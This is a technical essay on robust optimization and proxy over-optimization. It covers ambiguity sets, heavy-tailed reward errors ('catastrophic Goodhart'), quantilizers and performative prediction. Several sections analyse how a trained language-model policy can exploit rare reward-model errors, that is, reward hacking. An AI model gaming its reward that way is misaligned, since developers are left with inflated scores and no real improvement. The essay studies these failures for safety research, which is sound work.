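So being optimal for a robust problem is not enough to justify a penalty. The robust reading can still help by turning a tuning weight into a claim about errors. The earlier bound on the proxy's average error under a trained policy, with $\lambda=1/\beta$, implies that the policy's true value is at least its penalized score minus $\beta\log E_0[e^{\text{error}/\beta}]$. In the earlier example of a reward model that is wrong by 10 points on one response in a million, the subtracted term is only 0.02 points at $\beta=1$, so the penalized score is nearly a true lower bound. At $\beta=0.5$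 the term is 3.1 points. A developer who halves $\beta$ is in effect assuming that such errors are rarer or smaller, and other people can check that assumption against examples.

### Is it enough that the set contains the truth?

The usual reply to the regress is that containing the truth is much easier than identifying it. To specify the target, a developer would have to give the value of every possible response. To specify the set of correlated rewards takes one number, which Liu and colleagues suggest estimating from a sample of responses whose true reward is known. They use Fisher's transformation,

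$$z=\tfrac12\log\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which in large samples is roughly normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ labelled responses. If the sample correlation is 0.6 with 100 labels, the 95% interval for the true correlation runs from 0.46 to 0.71. Consider the earlier policy that raised the proxy by 1 standard deviation with a divergence of 1.25. At a correlation of 0.46, its worst case is still just above zero. With 50 labels, the lower limit would be 0.39 and the worst case would be −0.08.

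One hundred judgements are therefore enough to support a claim that this policy beats the reference policy, without anyone writing down the target. This is an advance on having to specify the reward, but the guarantee is weaker, since the policy's worst case falls from 0.2 at the estimated correlation to about 0.01 at the lower limit.

Fang and colleagues describe work by Jose Blanchet and others with an even weaker condition, under which the set need not contain the true distribution as long as it contains one with the same best decision. In the earlier example, the risky option is better than the safe payoff of 8.5 at any failure rate below 15%. If the true rate were 12%, a set containing only a rate of 10% would still lead to the right choice, although the forecast payoff would be slightly too high. But the decision-maker can rely on this only with some reason to think that the true rate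 is below 15%.

### Finding where the decision flips

That threshold suggests that a decision-maker could use the method without choosing a radius first, by calculating the worst case at every radius and seeing where the best option changes. The risky option stops being the better one at a chi-squared radius of 0.028, a KL radius of 0.012 or a total-variation radius of 0.05. These radii are hard to interpret on their own, but all three correspond to a failure rate of 15%, and an engineer may well have evidence about whether failures could be that common.

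Gotoh and colleagues recommend a related method for choosing the size of an ambiguity set. They object to setting it by a 95% confidence level because that figure is unrelated to the objective, so there is no reason to expect good decisions from it. Instead, they plot expected cost against worst-case sensitivity for sets of different sizes. The decision-maker can then choose the size beyond which reducing sensitivity further would raise expected cost too much.

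If no point on the curve offers an acceptable trade-off, changing the system may work better than changing the ambiguity set. In an inventory problem, Gotoh and colleagues add a contract that lets the retailer return goods, which reduces the sensitivity directly. Insurance would do the same for the risky option. A policy that costs 0.3 and pays 3 on failure leaves the expected payoff at 9 and cuts the standard deviation from 3 to 2.1. The safe option then becomes better at a failure rate of 17% instead of 15%.

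These methods work well when the possible errors vary along one dimension that people understand, such as a failure rate. They are less informative for a policy over millions of responses, where one radius corresponds to many different faults and no single number marks the threshold. A curve also cannot show an error that the set excludes.

Worst-case sensitivity is also limited to small errors. For the risky option at a failure rate of 40%, it predicts an expected payoff of 6.6, but the correct figure is 6.

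### Penalties without a boundary

Another reply is that a set need not have a sharp edge. The multiplier criterion of Hansen and Sargent charges the adversary a price $\lambda$ per unit of KL divergence from the model $q$. If $V_\lambda$ is the resulting value of an option, then for every distribution $p$

$$E_p[f]\;\ge\;V_\lambda-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The guarantee covers every model at once and weakens as the model moves away from $q$. The table compares it with the guarantee for a ball that includes failure rates up to 20%, using that ball's price of 12.3.

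| Actual failure rate | Actual expected payoff | Guarantee from the ball | Guarantee from the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 8 | 8.55 |
| 20% | 8 | 8 | 8.00 |
| 30% | 7 | None | 6.65 |
| 40% | 6 | None | 4.71 |

This answers the complaint that a set is worthless if the truth lies slightly outside it. However, λ must still be chosen, and it determines how quickly the guarantee weakens. With $\lambda=50$, the guarantee starts at 8.91 but drops below zero, the lowest possible payoff, before the failure rate reaches 40%. Like a KL ball, the penalty gives no protection against outcomes to which the model assigns zero probability.

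### Calibrating the set with target data

The best answer to the regress is evidence from outside the method. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses outcomes held out from training to correct both the centre of a Wasserstein ball and its measure of distance. For each held-out outcome, the method calculates the model's predicted probability of an outcome at or below it. If the model is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

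Suppose a policy's true quality is normally distributed with the standard deviation $\sigma$ that the model predicts, but its mean is $0.5\sigma$ lower than predicted. About 69% of the held-out outcomes will fall below the predicted median. The method uses this pattern to learn a map that lowers every predicted outcome by $0.5\sigma$, and applies the map to every distribution in the ball.

The original ball needs a radius of at least $0.5\sigma$ to contain the truth, however many scores the reward model produces. If the developer knows that the error is a simple shift, they can estimate it to within about $0.2\sigma$ from 100 direct judgements of quality, and to within $0.06\sigma$ from 1,000. The corrected ball then needs only that radius, because it has to allow for noise, which shrinks with more data, rather than a fixed bias. Refitting the original model might not reduce the radius this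 way, because a model of the wrong form can remain wrong with any amount of data.

The guarantee requires calibration data drawn independently from the population to which the decision applies. This is reasonable for an electricity company that observes demand every day. But training a language model changes its responses, so judgements of the initial model's responses don't come from the population that the trained model produces. The developer would have to collect new judgements as the model changes.

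Even judgements from the right population can miss the errors that matter. In the thousand-option example, a developer who judges 100 options at random will miss all ten noisy ones about 35% of the time. The sample correlation will then be around 0.71, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.79, which excludes the true value of 0.58.

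## What happens when optimization reaches cases where the proxy was never tested?

A sample of responses from the reference policy may miss the policy's rare failures and cannot include responses the policy never gives. Strong optimization can produce such responses, and extremal divergence occurs when the proxy stops tracking the target on them. Robust methods handle these untested cases in opposite ways, depending on what the ambiguity set contains.

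A KL or chi-squared ball around past outcomes excludes untested cases because it can only reweight outcomes that have already occurred. If an assistant that manages files never deleted a user's archive during testing, the worst-case distribution gives deletion zero probability, however large the radius.

The set of rewards correlated with the proxy puts no lower limit on rewards in situations the reference policy never reaches. A policy that enters such a situation even once in a billion runs has a worst-case expected reward of minus infinity. A robust policy therefore stays within the situations the reference policy reaches, even if there are better outcomes outside them.

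The problem is usually milder for language models, because they give almost every string some probability. But suppose a trained model gives a response 1% of the time when its reference probability was one in a trillion. This adds about 100 million to the chi-squared divergence. If the correlation between proxy and target is 0.6, that lowers the worst case by about 8,000 standard deviations of the target.

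### How often trained policies left the tested region

Liu and colleagues found that some policies entered situations not found under the reference policy. In theory, the estimated ratio of the new policy's behaviour to the reference policy's should grow without limit in those situations, which would keep the new policy out of them. The table gives the time that policies spent in such situations, in parts per million.

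| Environment | ORPO | ORPO, fuller training | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 382 | 184 | 0 |
| Tomatoes | 250 | 31 | 10 |

Liu and colleagues excluded visits to uncovered situations from their worst-case figures because including them would have required a lower limit on the reward. They describe dropping the whole trajectory in the main text, but only the uncovered situations in the notes to individual results.

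For the tomato world, they also give a formula that accounts for the omitted visits to uncovered situations by adding the share of time spent in them multiplied by the lowest possible reward. ORPO with fuller training has a better published worst case than max-min, but by this formula max-min is the safer policy if the reward in an uncovered situation could be lower than about −13,500 standard deviations. A reward that low is hard to believe when the target counts watered tomatoes, but it might be reasonable where a single mistake could kill someone.

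"Uncovered" here means absent from a sample. In the tomato world, the sample was 1,000 runs of the reference policy, so a situation that appears in none of them could still arise in about 0.3% of runs. Uncovered situations are also not always bad. In traffic, ORPO visited them most often and also had the best true return.

Staying within the tested region did not guarantee a good result either. Liu and colleagues used max-min to train a policy in the tomato world, assuming a correlation of 0.9. The policy spent only 13 millionths of its time in uncovered situations but still did much worse than the reference policy. The harm must have come almost entirely from situations that the reference policy had entered.

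A further test scored tomato policies under 20 randomly altered rewards. It used the original proxy for uncovered situations, so a policy that exploited the proxy there would have received full credit for doing so.

Banks use value-at-risk, the loss that a position exceeds only, say, 1% of the time. It doesn't measure how large the losses are in that 1%. A position that loses 10 with probability 2% has a value-at-risk of 10, while one that loses 1,000 with probability 0.5% has a value-at-risk of zero. Ruodu Wang (2021), in *Goodhart's Law and Risk Optimization*, proves that minimizing value-at-risk pushes losses into the part of the distribution that it leaves out, so a small error in the model can greatly change the true risk. He cites the Swiss bank UBS, whose systems treated top-rated mortgage securities as almost riskless. UBS increased its holdings of them more than tenfold between February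 2006 and September 2007. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, does not have this weakness under fairly general conditions. It is 10 for the position that can lose 10 and 500 for the one that can lose 1,000.

### Why a heavy tail makes the KL worst case infinite

Even when extreme harms are possible but very rare under the central model, a KL ball may give them too much weight.

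Let $H$ be a harm that is never negative, and let $p_t$ be the probability, under the central distribution, that it exceeds $t$. The harm is heavy-tailed if $p_t$ falls more slowly than any exponential, so that for every $a>0$, $p_t$ is eventually larger than $e^{-at}$. For such a harm, the worst-case average over a KL ball of any positive radius around the central distribution is infinite. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

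The adversary picks a number $c$ and a distant threshold $t$, and raises the probability of exceeding $t$ to $c/t$. It multiplies the probabilities of all outcomes above $t$ by one factor and those of all outcomes below $t$ by another. Harms above $t$ now contribute at least $(c/t)\times t=c$ to the average. The KL divergence from the centre is

$$\frac ct\log\frac{c/t}{p_t}+\Big(1-\frac ct\Big)\log\frac{1-c/t}{1-p_t}$$

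The second term vanishes as $t$ grows. When $t$ is larger than $c$, the first term is at most $(c/t)\log(1/p_t)$. Because the tail is heavy, $\log(1/p_t)$ is eventually less than $at$, so the first term is less than $ac$. This holds for every positive $a$, so the adversary can make the divergence arbitrarily small by choosing a large enough threshold. Since $c$ can be any number, the average harm has no upper limit.

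For example, suppose the harm exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for every $x$ above 1. Its average is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75. The table shows the effect of choosing $c=10$.

| Threshold | Central probability | Raised to | Average harm | KL used | Chi-squared used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
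| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.02 | 1 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

As the threshold moves out, the same increase in average harm uses less and less KL radius but more and more chi-squared radius. If $w$ is the ratio of new to old probability, the change in the average is

$$E_0[(w-1)(H-\mu)]\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the harm's mean and standard deviation at the centre. A chi-squared ball of radius 0.1 can therefore raise the average only from 1.5 to 1.77. This protection depends on the variance being finite. If the harm exceeded $x$ with probability $1/x^{1.5}$, its average would still be finite, but the chi-squared worst case would be infinite too.

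Every real harm has a limit, but if that limit is high, the worst-case average can still be large. If the harm in the table cannot exceed a million, a KL ball of radius 0.1 still contains distributions with an average harm above 2,800. If the harm instead has an exponential distribution with mean 1, the highest average in a ball of the same radius is only 1.52.

Researchers who study extreme events face the same problem. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) gives the example of engineers who have 200 years of wind records and must design a skyscraper for a wind that comes once in 1,000 years. The usual method fits one of a few standard tail shapes to the largest observations and extrapolates. Blanchet and Murthy surround the fitted distribution with an ambiguity set and calculate the highest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to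 an extreme wind.

The next table shows such worst cases for a KL radius of 0.1 and a chi-squared radius of 0.2. These two radii allow about the same errors in common events.

| Central probability | Worst case, KL | Worst case, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 0.045% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.68% | 0.0014% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.47% | 0.000045% |

The KL ball allows an event with a central probability of one in a trillion to have a probability of about one in 200. A smaller radius lowers the probabilities in the table but doesn't make them fall much faster from row to row. Blanchet and Murthy consider such estimates too pessimistic to be useful. They recommend Rényi divergences, a family indexed by an order $\alpha$, where order 1 is KL and order 2 is equivalent to chi-squared. For any order above 1, a central tail that falls like $1/x^k$ becomes a worst-case tail that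 falls roughly like $1/x^{k(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$, which is heavier but still a power law.

The analyst can use this to choose the order. If the data suggest $k=3$ but are consistent with a value as low as 2, order 3 gives a worst-case tail with $k=2$. The method still assumes that the largest observed events are informative about larger ones. Two centuries of ordinary storms, for example, may provide little evidence about a kind of storm that has not yet occurred.

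### The same calculation for an optimizer

Kwa and colleagues studied the KL penalty in language-model training, where a proxy score takes the place of the harm and a policy optimized for high scores takes the place of the adversary. If the score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. In the first table, a policy that produces scores above a million once in 100,000 responses raises its average by 15 at a KL divergence of 0.0003. No penalty weight $\beta$ prevents this, because the penalized objective has no maximum.

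The policy may gain nothing on the target. If the target is light-tailed under the reference policy, a tiny KL divergence from that policy cannot change the target's average much, so the excess score must come almost entirely from error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though in this result the target's average only ends up back at its value under the reference policy.

Training may never find such policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would grow together, which would still allow real improvement. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value, as some developers do. Once scores are very high, a policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good.

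Light-tailed errors are much less harmful if they are independent of the target. When the score is the target $V$ plus an error $X$, the factor $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ by which the best policy multiplies each reference probability splits into

$$e^{V/\beta}\times e^{X/\beta}$$

If $V$ and $X$ are independent and both factors have finite averages, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of $V$. The target then improves exactly as much as if the policy had optimized it directly with the same $\beta$. The error only moves the policy further from the reference than direct optimization would.

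Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the larger one, Starling 7B. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though Starling's distribution on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling overrated. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

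This is evidence against an easily found heavy tail, but it cannot rule one out. A sample of 16,000 responses contains almost no information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and the harm in the first table becomes extreme for events much rarer than that. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their search covered a tiny part of the space of possible strings.

### When the error depends on the target

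The reassuring result assumes independent errors, an assumption that Kwa and colleagues say real reward models seem to violate. Earlier experiments had found over-optimization with small reward models, which should not have happened if those models' errors were light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence was the reason.

Kwa and colleagues give an example of how little the error needs to depend on the target to make extreme scores less useful. The target is standard normal. The proxy has normal error with variance 4 when the target lies between −1 and 1, and is exact otherwise. The error averages zero at every target value. If the proxy had the same error everywhere, a score of 50 would mean an average target of 10. Here it means an average just below 1, because an ordinary option with a huge error is far more likely than an option truly worth 50. Kwa and colleagues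 say this average approaches 0 as the score grows, but among options scored with error, very high scores are most likely to come from those with targets nearest 1. Extreme scores are therefore less useful than they would be if the proxy also had error for the best options.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine dependence more generally. If target and error are jointly normal and the target has the larger variance, selecting ever higher scores keeps raising the target. Its average rises in proportion to the score, at a rate of

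$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(V+X)}$$

This is the ordinary regression slope of target on proxy. The correlation between proxy and target among the selected options falls towards zero, but selection does no harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

Their second example has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the target is small. The target is never negative and averages 1. If the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, the average target among options scoring above 100 is about one millionth. Optimization drives the average target toward zero, its lowest possible value, whereas an independent heavy-tailed error could leave it at 1. Lighter power-law tails make this decline faster, so the weight of the tail alone does not determine how bad the result is.

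Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed this relationship to make a point, and they offer no evidence that reward models behave this way. But the general pattern is plausible. A human judge may give a manipulative response a very high score because of the manipulation that makes it bad.

The bound by Laidlaw and colleagues does not assume independence. Given the correlation between proxy and target, it limits the possible loss under any form of dependence, as long as the proxy and target have finite variance under the reference policy and the chi-squared divergence is finite.

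### What a Wasserstein ball needs instead

A Wasserstein ball can cover the deleted archive, but it avoids an infinite worst case only if harm does not grow too fast with distance. If harm grows at most in proportion to distance, the worst case stays within the limit given earlier. If harm grows with the square of distance, an adversary with a radius of $r$ can move a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability a distance of $r/\varepsilon$ and raise the average in proportion to

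$$\varepsilon\times\left(\frac r\varepsilon\right)^2=\frac{r^2}{\varepsilon}$$

which has no limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. An analyst can solve this by charging for the square of the distance moved, and Wang's result for expected shortfall needs a similar match between the measure of distance and the growth of losses.

For a learned reward, the corresponding assumption concerns the proxy's error. If moving one unit from one response to another never changes the error by more than $L$ points, then

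$$\text{average error, new policy}\;\le\;\text{average error, tested responses}+L\times\text{distance}$$

where the distance is the Wasserstein distance between the new responses and the tested ones. If the proxy is right on average for the tested responses, $L$ is 0.5 and the policy has moved 4 units, the proxy can overstate the new policy's value by at most 2 points. The bound requires no overlap between the old and new responses, which is a real advantage over KL and chi-squared.

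It is hard to find a distance for which $L$ is small. Changing "10 mg" to "100 mg" in medical advice adds one character and may turn a safe answer into a lethal one. If a reward model misses the change, its error jumps over a very short distance. Testing nearby responses can show how quickly the error changes among them, but not that it stays smooth further away.

### Capping how much more likely anything becomes

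A simpler way to limit optimization is to cap the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this in a 2016 workshop paper on quantilizers. MIRI's 2015 announcement of the work, *New paper*, uses the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

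A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy score and samples from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their reference probabilities. With $q=1\%$, it picks a random action from the best-scoring 1%. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $c$ is any cost that is never negative, and $w$ is again the probability ratio, then

$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]=E_0[w\,c]\;\le\;\frac1q\,E_0[c]$$

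If one in a million of the strategies that human traders use would cause a crash, a 1% quantilizer chooses such a strategy with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. The developer doesn't need to know which strategies these are or how the proxy scores them.

This is also a worst case over a set, here the set of all hidden costs that average at most $C$ under the reference policy, which is all the developer knows about the cost. The adversary puts all of the cost on the action whose probability the policy has raised by the largest factor relative to the reference policy, so the worst-case average cost is $C$ times that factor. Among all policies that keep this factor at or below $1/q$, the quantilizer has the highest average score.

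The cap works with heavier tails than the other limits do. It needs only a finite average, while the chi-squared worst case needs a finite variance and the KL worst case can be infinite unless the tail is at least as light as an exponential. If the heavy-tailed variable in the first table is a proxy score, a 1% quantilizer raises the average score from 1.5 to about 7 and cannot raise it further.

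In the earlier example of a thousand options, a 1% quantilizer picks at random from the ten highest-scoring options. About six of these are ordinary options, and the pick is worth about 1.3 on average, more than either the top-scoring option or the max-min policy's choice. But the quantilizer's worst case over correlated rewards is about −5. It does well here because only a few options have very noisy scores, which a correlation alone would not establish.

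The cost bound is useful only for harms that are rare under the reference policy. Drawing N responses and keeping the best also has a cap, since it makes no response more than N times as likely as it was under that policy. In the mathematics experiment with N = 512, accuracy fell despite this cap. The reference policy often gave wrong answers, and 512 times a common error rate is more than 100%, so the cap allowed every answer to be wrong.

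The cap must also apply to whole plans. A system that takes 100 steps, each with a cap of 2, can make a particular sequence $2^{100}$ times as likely. To keep that factor below 100, the cap on each step would have to be about 1.05.

A quantilizer also cannot take actions that the reference policy never takes, and it gains little from actions that policy takes very rarely. If people would find an excellent plan once in a billion attempts, a 1% quantilizer based on human behavior would find it at most once in 10 million.

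## What happens when acting on the proxy breaks its link to the target?

A proxy can also fail at ordinary values. Suppose pupils who score well on a test have usually learned more, so a school tries to raise scores by coaching everyone in exam technique. The coached pupils' scores are within the range the school is used to, but a given score now indicates less learning. This is an example of causal divergence, in which the proxy and target are correlated but changing the proxy does not change the target as the correlation suggests.

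Let the score $X$ and learning $Y$ both be standard normal, with a correlation of 0.8. A pupil who scores one point higher has then learned 0.8 points more on average. Learning may raise scores, good scores may encourage pupils to study, or helpful parents may improve both. To separate these possibilities, write

$$Y=bX+e$$

where $b$ is the effect on learning of changing the score, and $e$ is the rest of learning, which may be correlated with the score. The slope that the school observes is $b+\mathrm{Cov}(X,e)=0.8$. An effect of 0 with a covariance of 0.8 produces exactly the same data as an effect of 0.8 with a covariance of 0. The school could test a million pupils without finding out which is true.

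An ambiguity set around the observed data covers errors in measuring how scores and learning go together now. It need not contain the distribution that results when someone acts on the scores. Suppose the answers leak, and scores come to depend only on who has seen them. Even if scores and learning each keep their old distribution, the correlation between them falls to zero. The KL divergence of the new joint distribution from the old one is

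$$\frac12\left(\frac{2}{0.36}-2+\log 0.36\right)=1.27$$

where $0.36=1-0.8^2$. With 1,000 pupils, the statistical radius is 0.0019, about 660 times too small.

### The price of a generic ball

The school could enlarge the ball to a radius of 1.27. By the formula $\sigma\sqrt{2r}$, that ball also allows average learning to fall by 1.59 standard deviations for reasons unrelated to the test, such as a long teachers' strike. Even if the adversary must leave the distribution of scores unchanged, average learning can fall by 0.96 standard deviations.

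Suppose coaching would raise every score by one point, so the correlation predicts a gain of 0.8 in learning. Tutoring improves learning directly, and trials have shown a gain of 0.5. The table gives each option's worst-case average learning, relative to today's average.

| Method | Coaching | Tutoring | Neither | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the correlation | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | Coaching |
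| Ball around each programme's forecast | −0.79 | −1.09 | 0 | Neither |
| Ball around all three forecasts | −0.79 | −1.09 | −1.59 | Coaching |
| Only $b$ varies, from 0 to 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | Tutoring |

The ball lowers every forecast it is applied to by 1.59. If the school treats today's average as known, it rejects both programmes, including the one that works. If it applies the ball to all three options, their order does not change and coaching still ranks first. The set in the last row lowers only the forecast for coaching, because only that forecast relies on $b$.

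The narrow set can be wrong too. If coaching takes time away from lessons, $b$ may be negative, which the set excludes. But the school can find out whether it does, whereas it is hard to say what evidence would favour a KL radius of 1.27 over one of 0.5.

### When the data respond to the decision

Machine-learning researchers study this kind of feedback as performative prediction, in which using a predictive model changes the data it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts pupils' success partly from the number of books at home, where families who learn this can buy more books. The feedback can also occur without anyone gaming the model. For example, a navigation system can send so many drivers down the fastest route that it becomes congested.

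The distribution map assigns to each decision $\theta$ the distribution $\mathcal D(\theta)$ of the data that follow it. If $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the loss, the performative optimum minimizes

$$E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

where $\theta$ affects both the loss and the data. A performatively stable decision meets a different condition. It is the best decision for the data that it has itself produced, so retraining on those data would not change it.

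A toy example in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) shows that a stable decision can be much worse than the best one. The loss is $\theta Z$, where $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1 and $Z$ is normal with mean $a_1\theta+a_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With $a_0=a_1=1$ and $h=-\theta$, one can read this as a seller who brings $h$ units to a market where the average price is $1-h$. Average earnings are $h(1-h)$, so the best quantity is 0.5, which earns 0.25 on average. A seller who takes the initial average price of 1 as given sells the maximum of 1 unit, and the average price falls to zero. That decision earns nothing on average, but it is stable because no other quantity would earn more at an average price of zero.

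Ordinary distributionally robust optimization does not solve the seller's problem. With $\sigma=1$ and a KL ball of radius 0.02 around the initial price distribution, the worst-case average price is 0.8, so the seller still sells everything. The ball needs a radius of 0.5 to include the average price of zero that results from selling everything, but then the worst-case average price is zero and the seller has no reason to sell anything.

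### A ball around the response

Xue and Sun instead use a decision-dependent ambiguity set, which changes with the decision taken. The analyst states a nominal map $\mathcal D$, a best guess at how the data respond. The set contains every map whose distribution lies within KL divergence $r$ of $\mathcal D(\theta)$ at every $\theta$. The worst-case loss is

$$\min_{\lambda>0}\left\{\lambda\log E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\!\left[e^{\ell(Z;\theta)/\lambda}\right]+\lambda r\right\}$$

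This is the KL dual written for losses, with a centre that changes with $\theta$. To solve it, Xue and Sun alternate between two steps. With $\lambda$ fixed, they choose $\theta$ to minimize the average of $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, an ordinary performative problem with a steeper loss. They then hold $\theta$ fixed and search for the best $\lambda$. An analyst can also choose $\lambda$ directly instead of setting a radius.

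In the toy example, the worst-case loss is

$$a_1\theta^2+a_0\theta+\sigma\sqrt{2r}\,|\theta|$$

so robustness amounts to a penalty on the absolute value of $\theta$. With a radius of 0.02, the seller pays a penalty of 0.2 per unit and sells 0.4 instead of 0.5. The next table shows average earnings if the nominal map, in which each unit sold lowers the price by 1, is wrong.

| True fall in price per unit | Sell 0.5 (trust the map) | Sell 0.4 (robust) | Best possible |
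|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.320 | 0.500 |
| 1.0 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.160 | 0.167 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.125 |

Caution costs the robust seller 0.01 if the map is right. It also costs money if the market is less sensitive than expected, but the seller gains if the market is more sensitive. The robust forecast of 0.16 holds as long as the price falls by no more than 1.5 per unit.

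Within the stated range of $\theta$, both sellers sell the whole unit once $a_1$ is small, so the robust decision loses its advantage in the worst case. With the numbers used here, that advantage never exceeds 0.02. Xue and Sun say it grows without limit as $a_1$ approaches zero, which would be true if $\theta$ could be arbitrarily large.

They also bound how much worse each decision is than the true optimum. For losses between 0 and $B$, trusting the nominal map costs at most

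$$\sqrt2\,B\,\max_\theta\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal D_{\text{true}}(\theta)\,\|\,\mathcal D(\theta))}$$

A mistake about the response to any decision loosens this bound, even if nobody would choose that decision. The published bound for the robust decision is roughly $\sqrt{r\,\mathrm{Var}}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the loss at the true optimum under the nominal map. It holds only if the ball contains the true response to the robust decision.

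The proof of the second bound mistakenly uses the true average loss instead of the nominal average, and it drops a factor of $\sqrt2$. The main term should be $2\sqrt{2r\,\mathrm{Var}}$, and the ball must also contain the true response to the best decision. The first row of the table shows that this extra condition matters. The ball contains the true response to selling 0.4, but the robust seller earns 0.18 less than the best possible, which exceeds the published bound of 0.14. The corrected bound still has the advantage of not depending on the response to every possible decision. But both results are upper limits, so comparing them doesn't prove that the robust decision is better.

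### Tests on credit scoring

Xue and Sun tested the method on 14,878 credit records. Applicants could change three of nine features to look less likely to default without changing whether they would default, so this is a case of causal divergence. The size of each change was $\varepsilon$ times the classifier's weight on that feature. The nominal map set $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, and the true value ranged from 0 to 1 in the widest test.

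A larger radius made the classifier's loss more even across that range. At a radius of 0.04, the robust classifier also had a lower error rate than the ordinary one at every $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1, with equal weight on errors about defaulters and non-defaulters. When the radius was too large, the robust classifier had a higher loss than one that trusted the map.

Xue and Sun chose the radius by listing the responses they wanted to cover and looking for the smallest ball that contained all of them at the resulting decision. This requires a range for $\varepsilon$, and with that range one could take the worst case over $\varepsilon$ directly, as the school did with $b$, and avoid the irrelevant distributions in the ball. Xue and Sun compared their classifier only with one that trusted the nominal map, so it isn't clear whether the ball adds anything in this test.

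A map linking a proxy to its target can also be accurate for a population overall but wrong for a subgroup. In a simulation with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, increasing robustness narrowed the gap between the groups' losses but raised the average loss. Xue and Sun needed group labels for only 125 people to choose a robustness setting that kept the minority's loss roughly within 25% of the majority's.

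### What a moving set gains when the response is known

Decision-dependent sets are harder to compute with, so it matters how much they improve decisions. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2026) compares them with fixed sets for a newsvendor who chooses both prices and stock. Raising the price of one product lowers expected demand for it and raises demand for similar products. The decision-dependent set limits the mean and spread of demand to a range around values calculated from the prices. In the fixed set, the range doesn't change with the prices, so raising a price appears not to reduce sales.

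With three products and 100 demand scenarios, the decision-dependent set lowered costs on new data by up to 11%. It reduced disappointment, the amount by which actual costs exceeded the forecast, by up to 65%. Most of the improvement came from tracking how prices change average demand, and modelling their effect on the spread of demand added little. In a second application, choosing where to build facilities, costs fell by up to 7%.

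In the medium and large cases, the newsvendor problem took 2 to 25 times as long to solve as it did with a fixed set. With three products and 5,000 scenarios, Rahimian and Mehrotra's algorithm took up to about 24 minutes on average, compared with less than a minute for problems with a fixed set. The extra time seems reasonable for a decision made once a season.

The test demand came from the same price formula that the decision-dependent set used. The experiment therefore measures how much worse the decisions are when the analyst ignores a response that could have been modelled correctly. It doesn't test what happens when the formula is wrong. The set allowed average demand to differ from the formula by up to 50%, which might protect against a moderate error, but checking this would need a separate experiment.

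### Sets built from a causal model

Another approach uses causal knowledge to remove implausible distributions from the set. A structural causal model expresses each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) builds a Wasserstein set that keeps these functions fixed and lets the adversary change only the distribution of each noise term. This set lies inside an older one that preserves only the causal graph, which records which variables affect which but not how strongly. Both lie inside the ordinary Wasserstein ball of the same radius.

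In their test, education equals $\alpha$ times age plus noise, in standard units. When the loss was the squared difference between age and education, its worst case over the graph-only set was 5.5% higher than over the new set at a radius of 0.1, and 29.6% higher at 0.4. When the loss was the size of the sum of age and education, the gap was about 1% or less. The amount of data an ordinary Wasserstein ball needs grows steeply with the number of variables, and the new set avoids this. If each variable is a single number, halving the new set's radius takes about four times as much data, however many variables there are.

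Ehyaei and colleagues designed the set for population changes that the decision does not cause. If the school applies it to coaching, the result depends on the causal model it assumes. Suppose the school assumes that learning causes scores, with score equal to 0.8 times learning plus noise. Coaching then changes only the noise in the score, and learning is unaffected under every distribution in the set. If the school instead assumes that scores cause learning, with learning equal to 0.8 times the score plus noise, every distribution that keeps this equation gives a gain in learning of 0.8 for each extra point of score. Both models fit the observed data perfectly, and under the second, a larger radius would not allow for the possibility that the effect is zero.

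The graph-only set lets the effect vary, so it is safer when the effect's strength is uncertain. Neither set allows for a hidden common cause, such as helpful parents whom the school has not recorded. Ehyaei and colleagues assume there is none and that each equation has additive noise. They have not yet found a dual formula that would make the worst case easy to optimize against.

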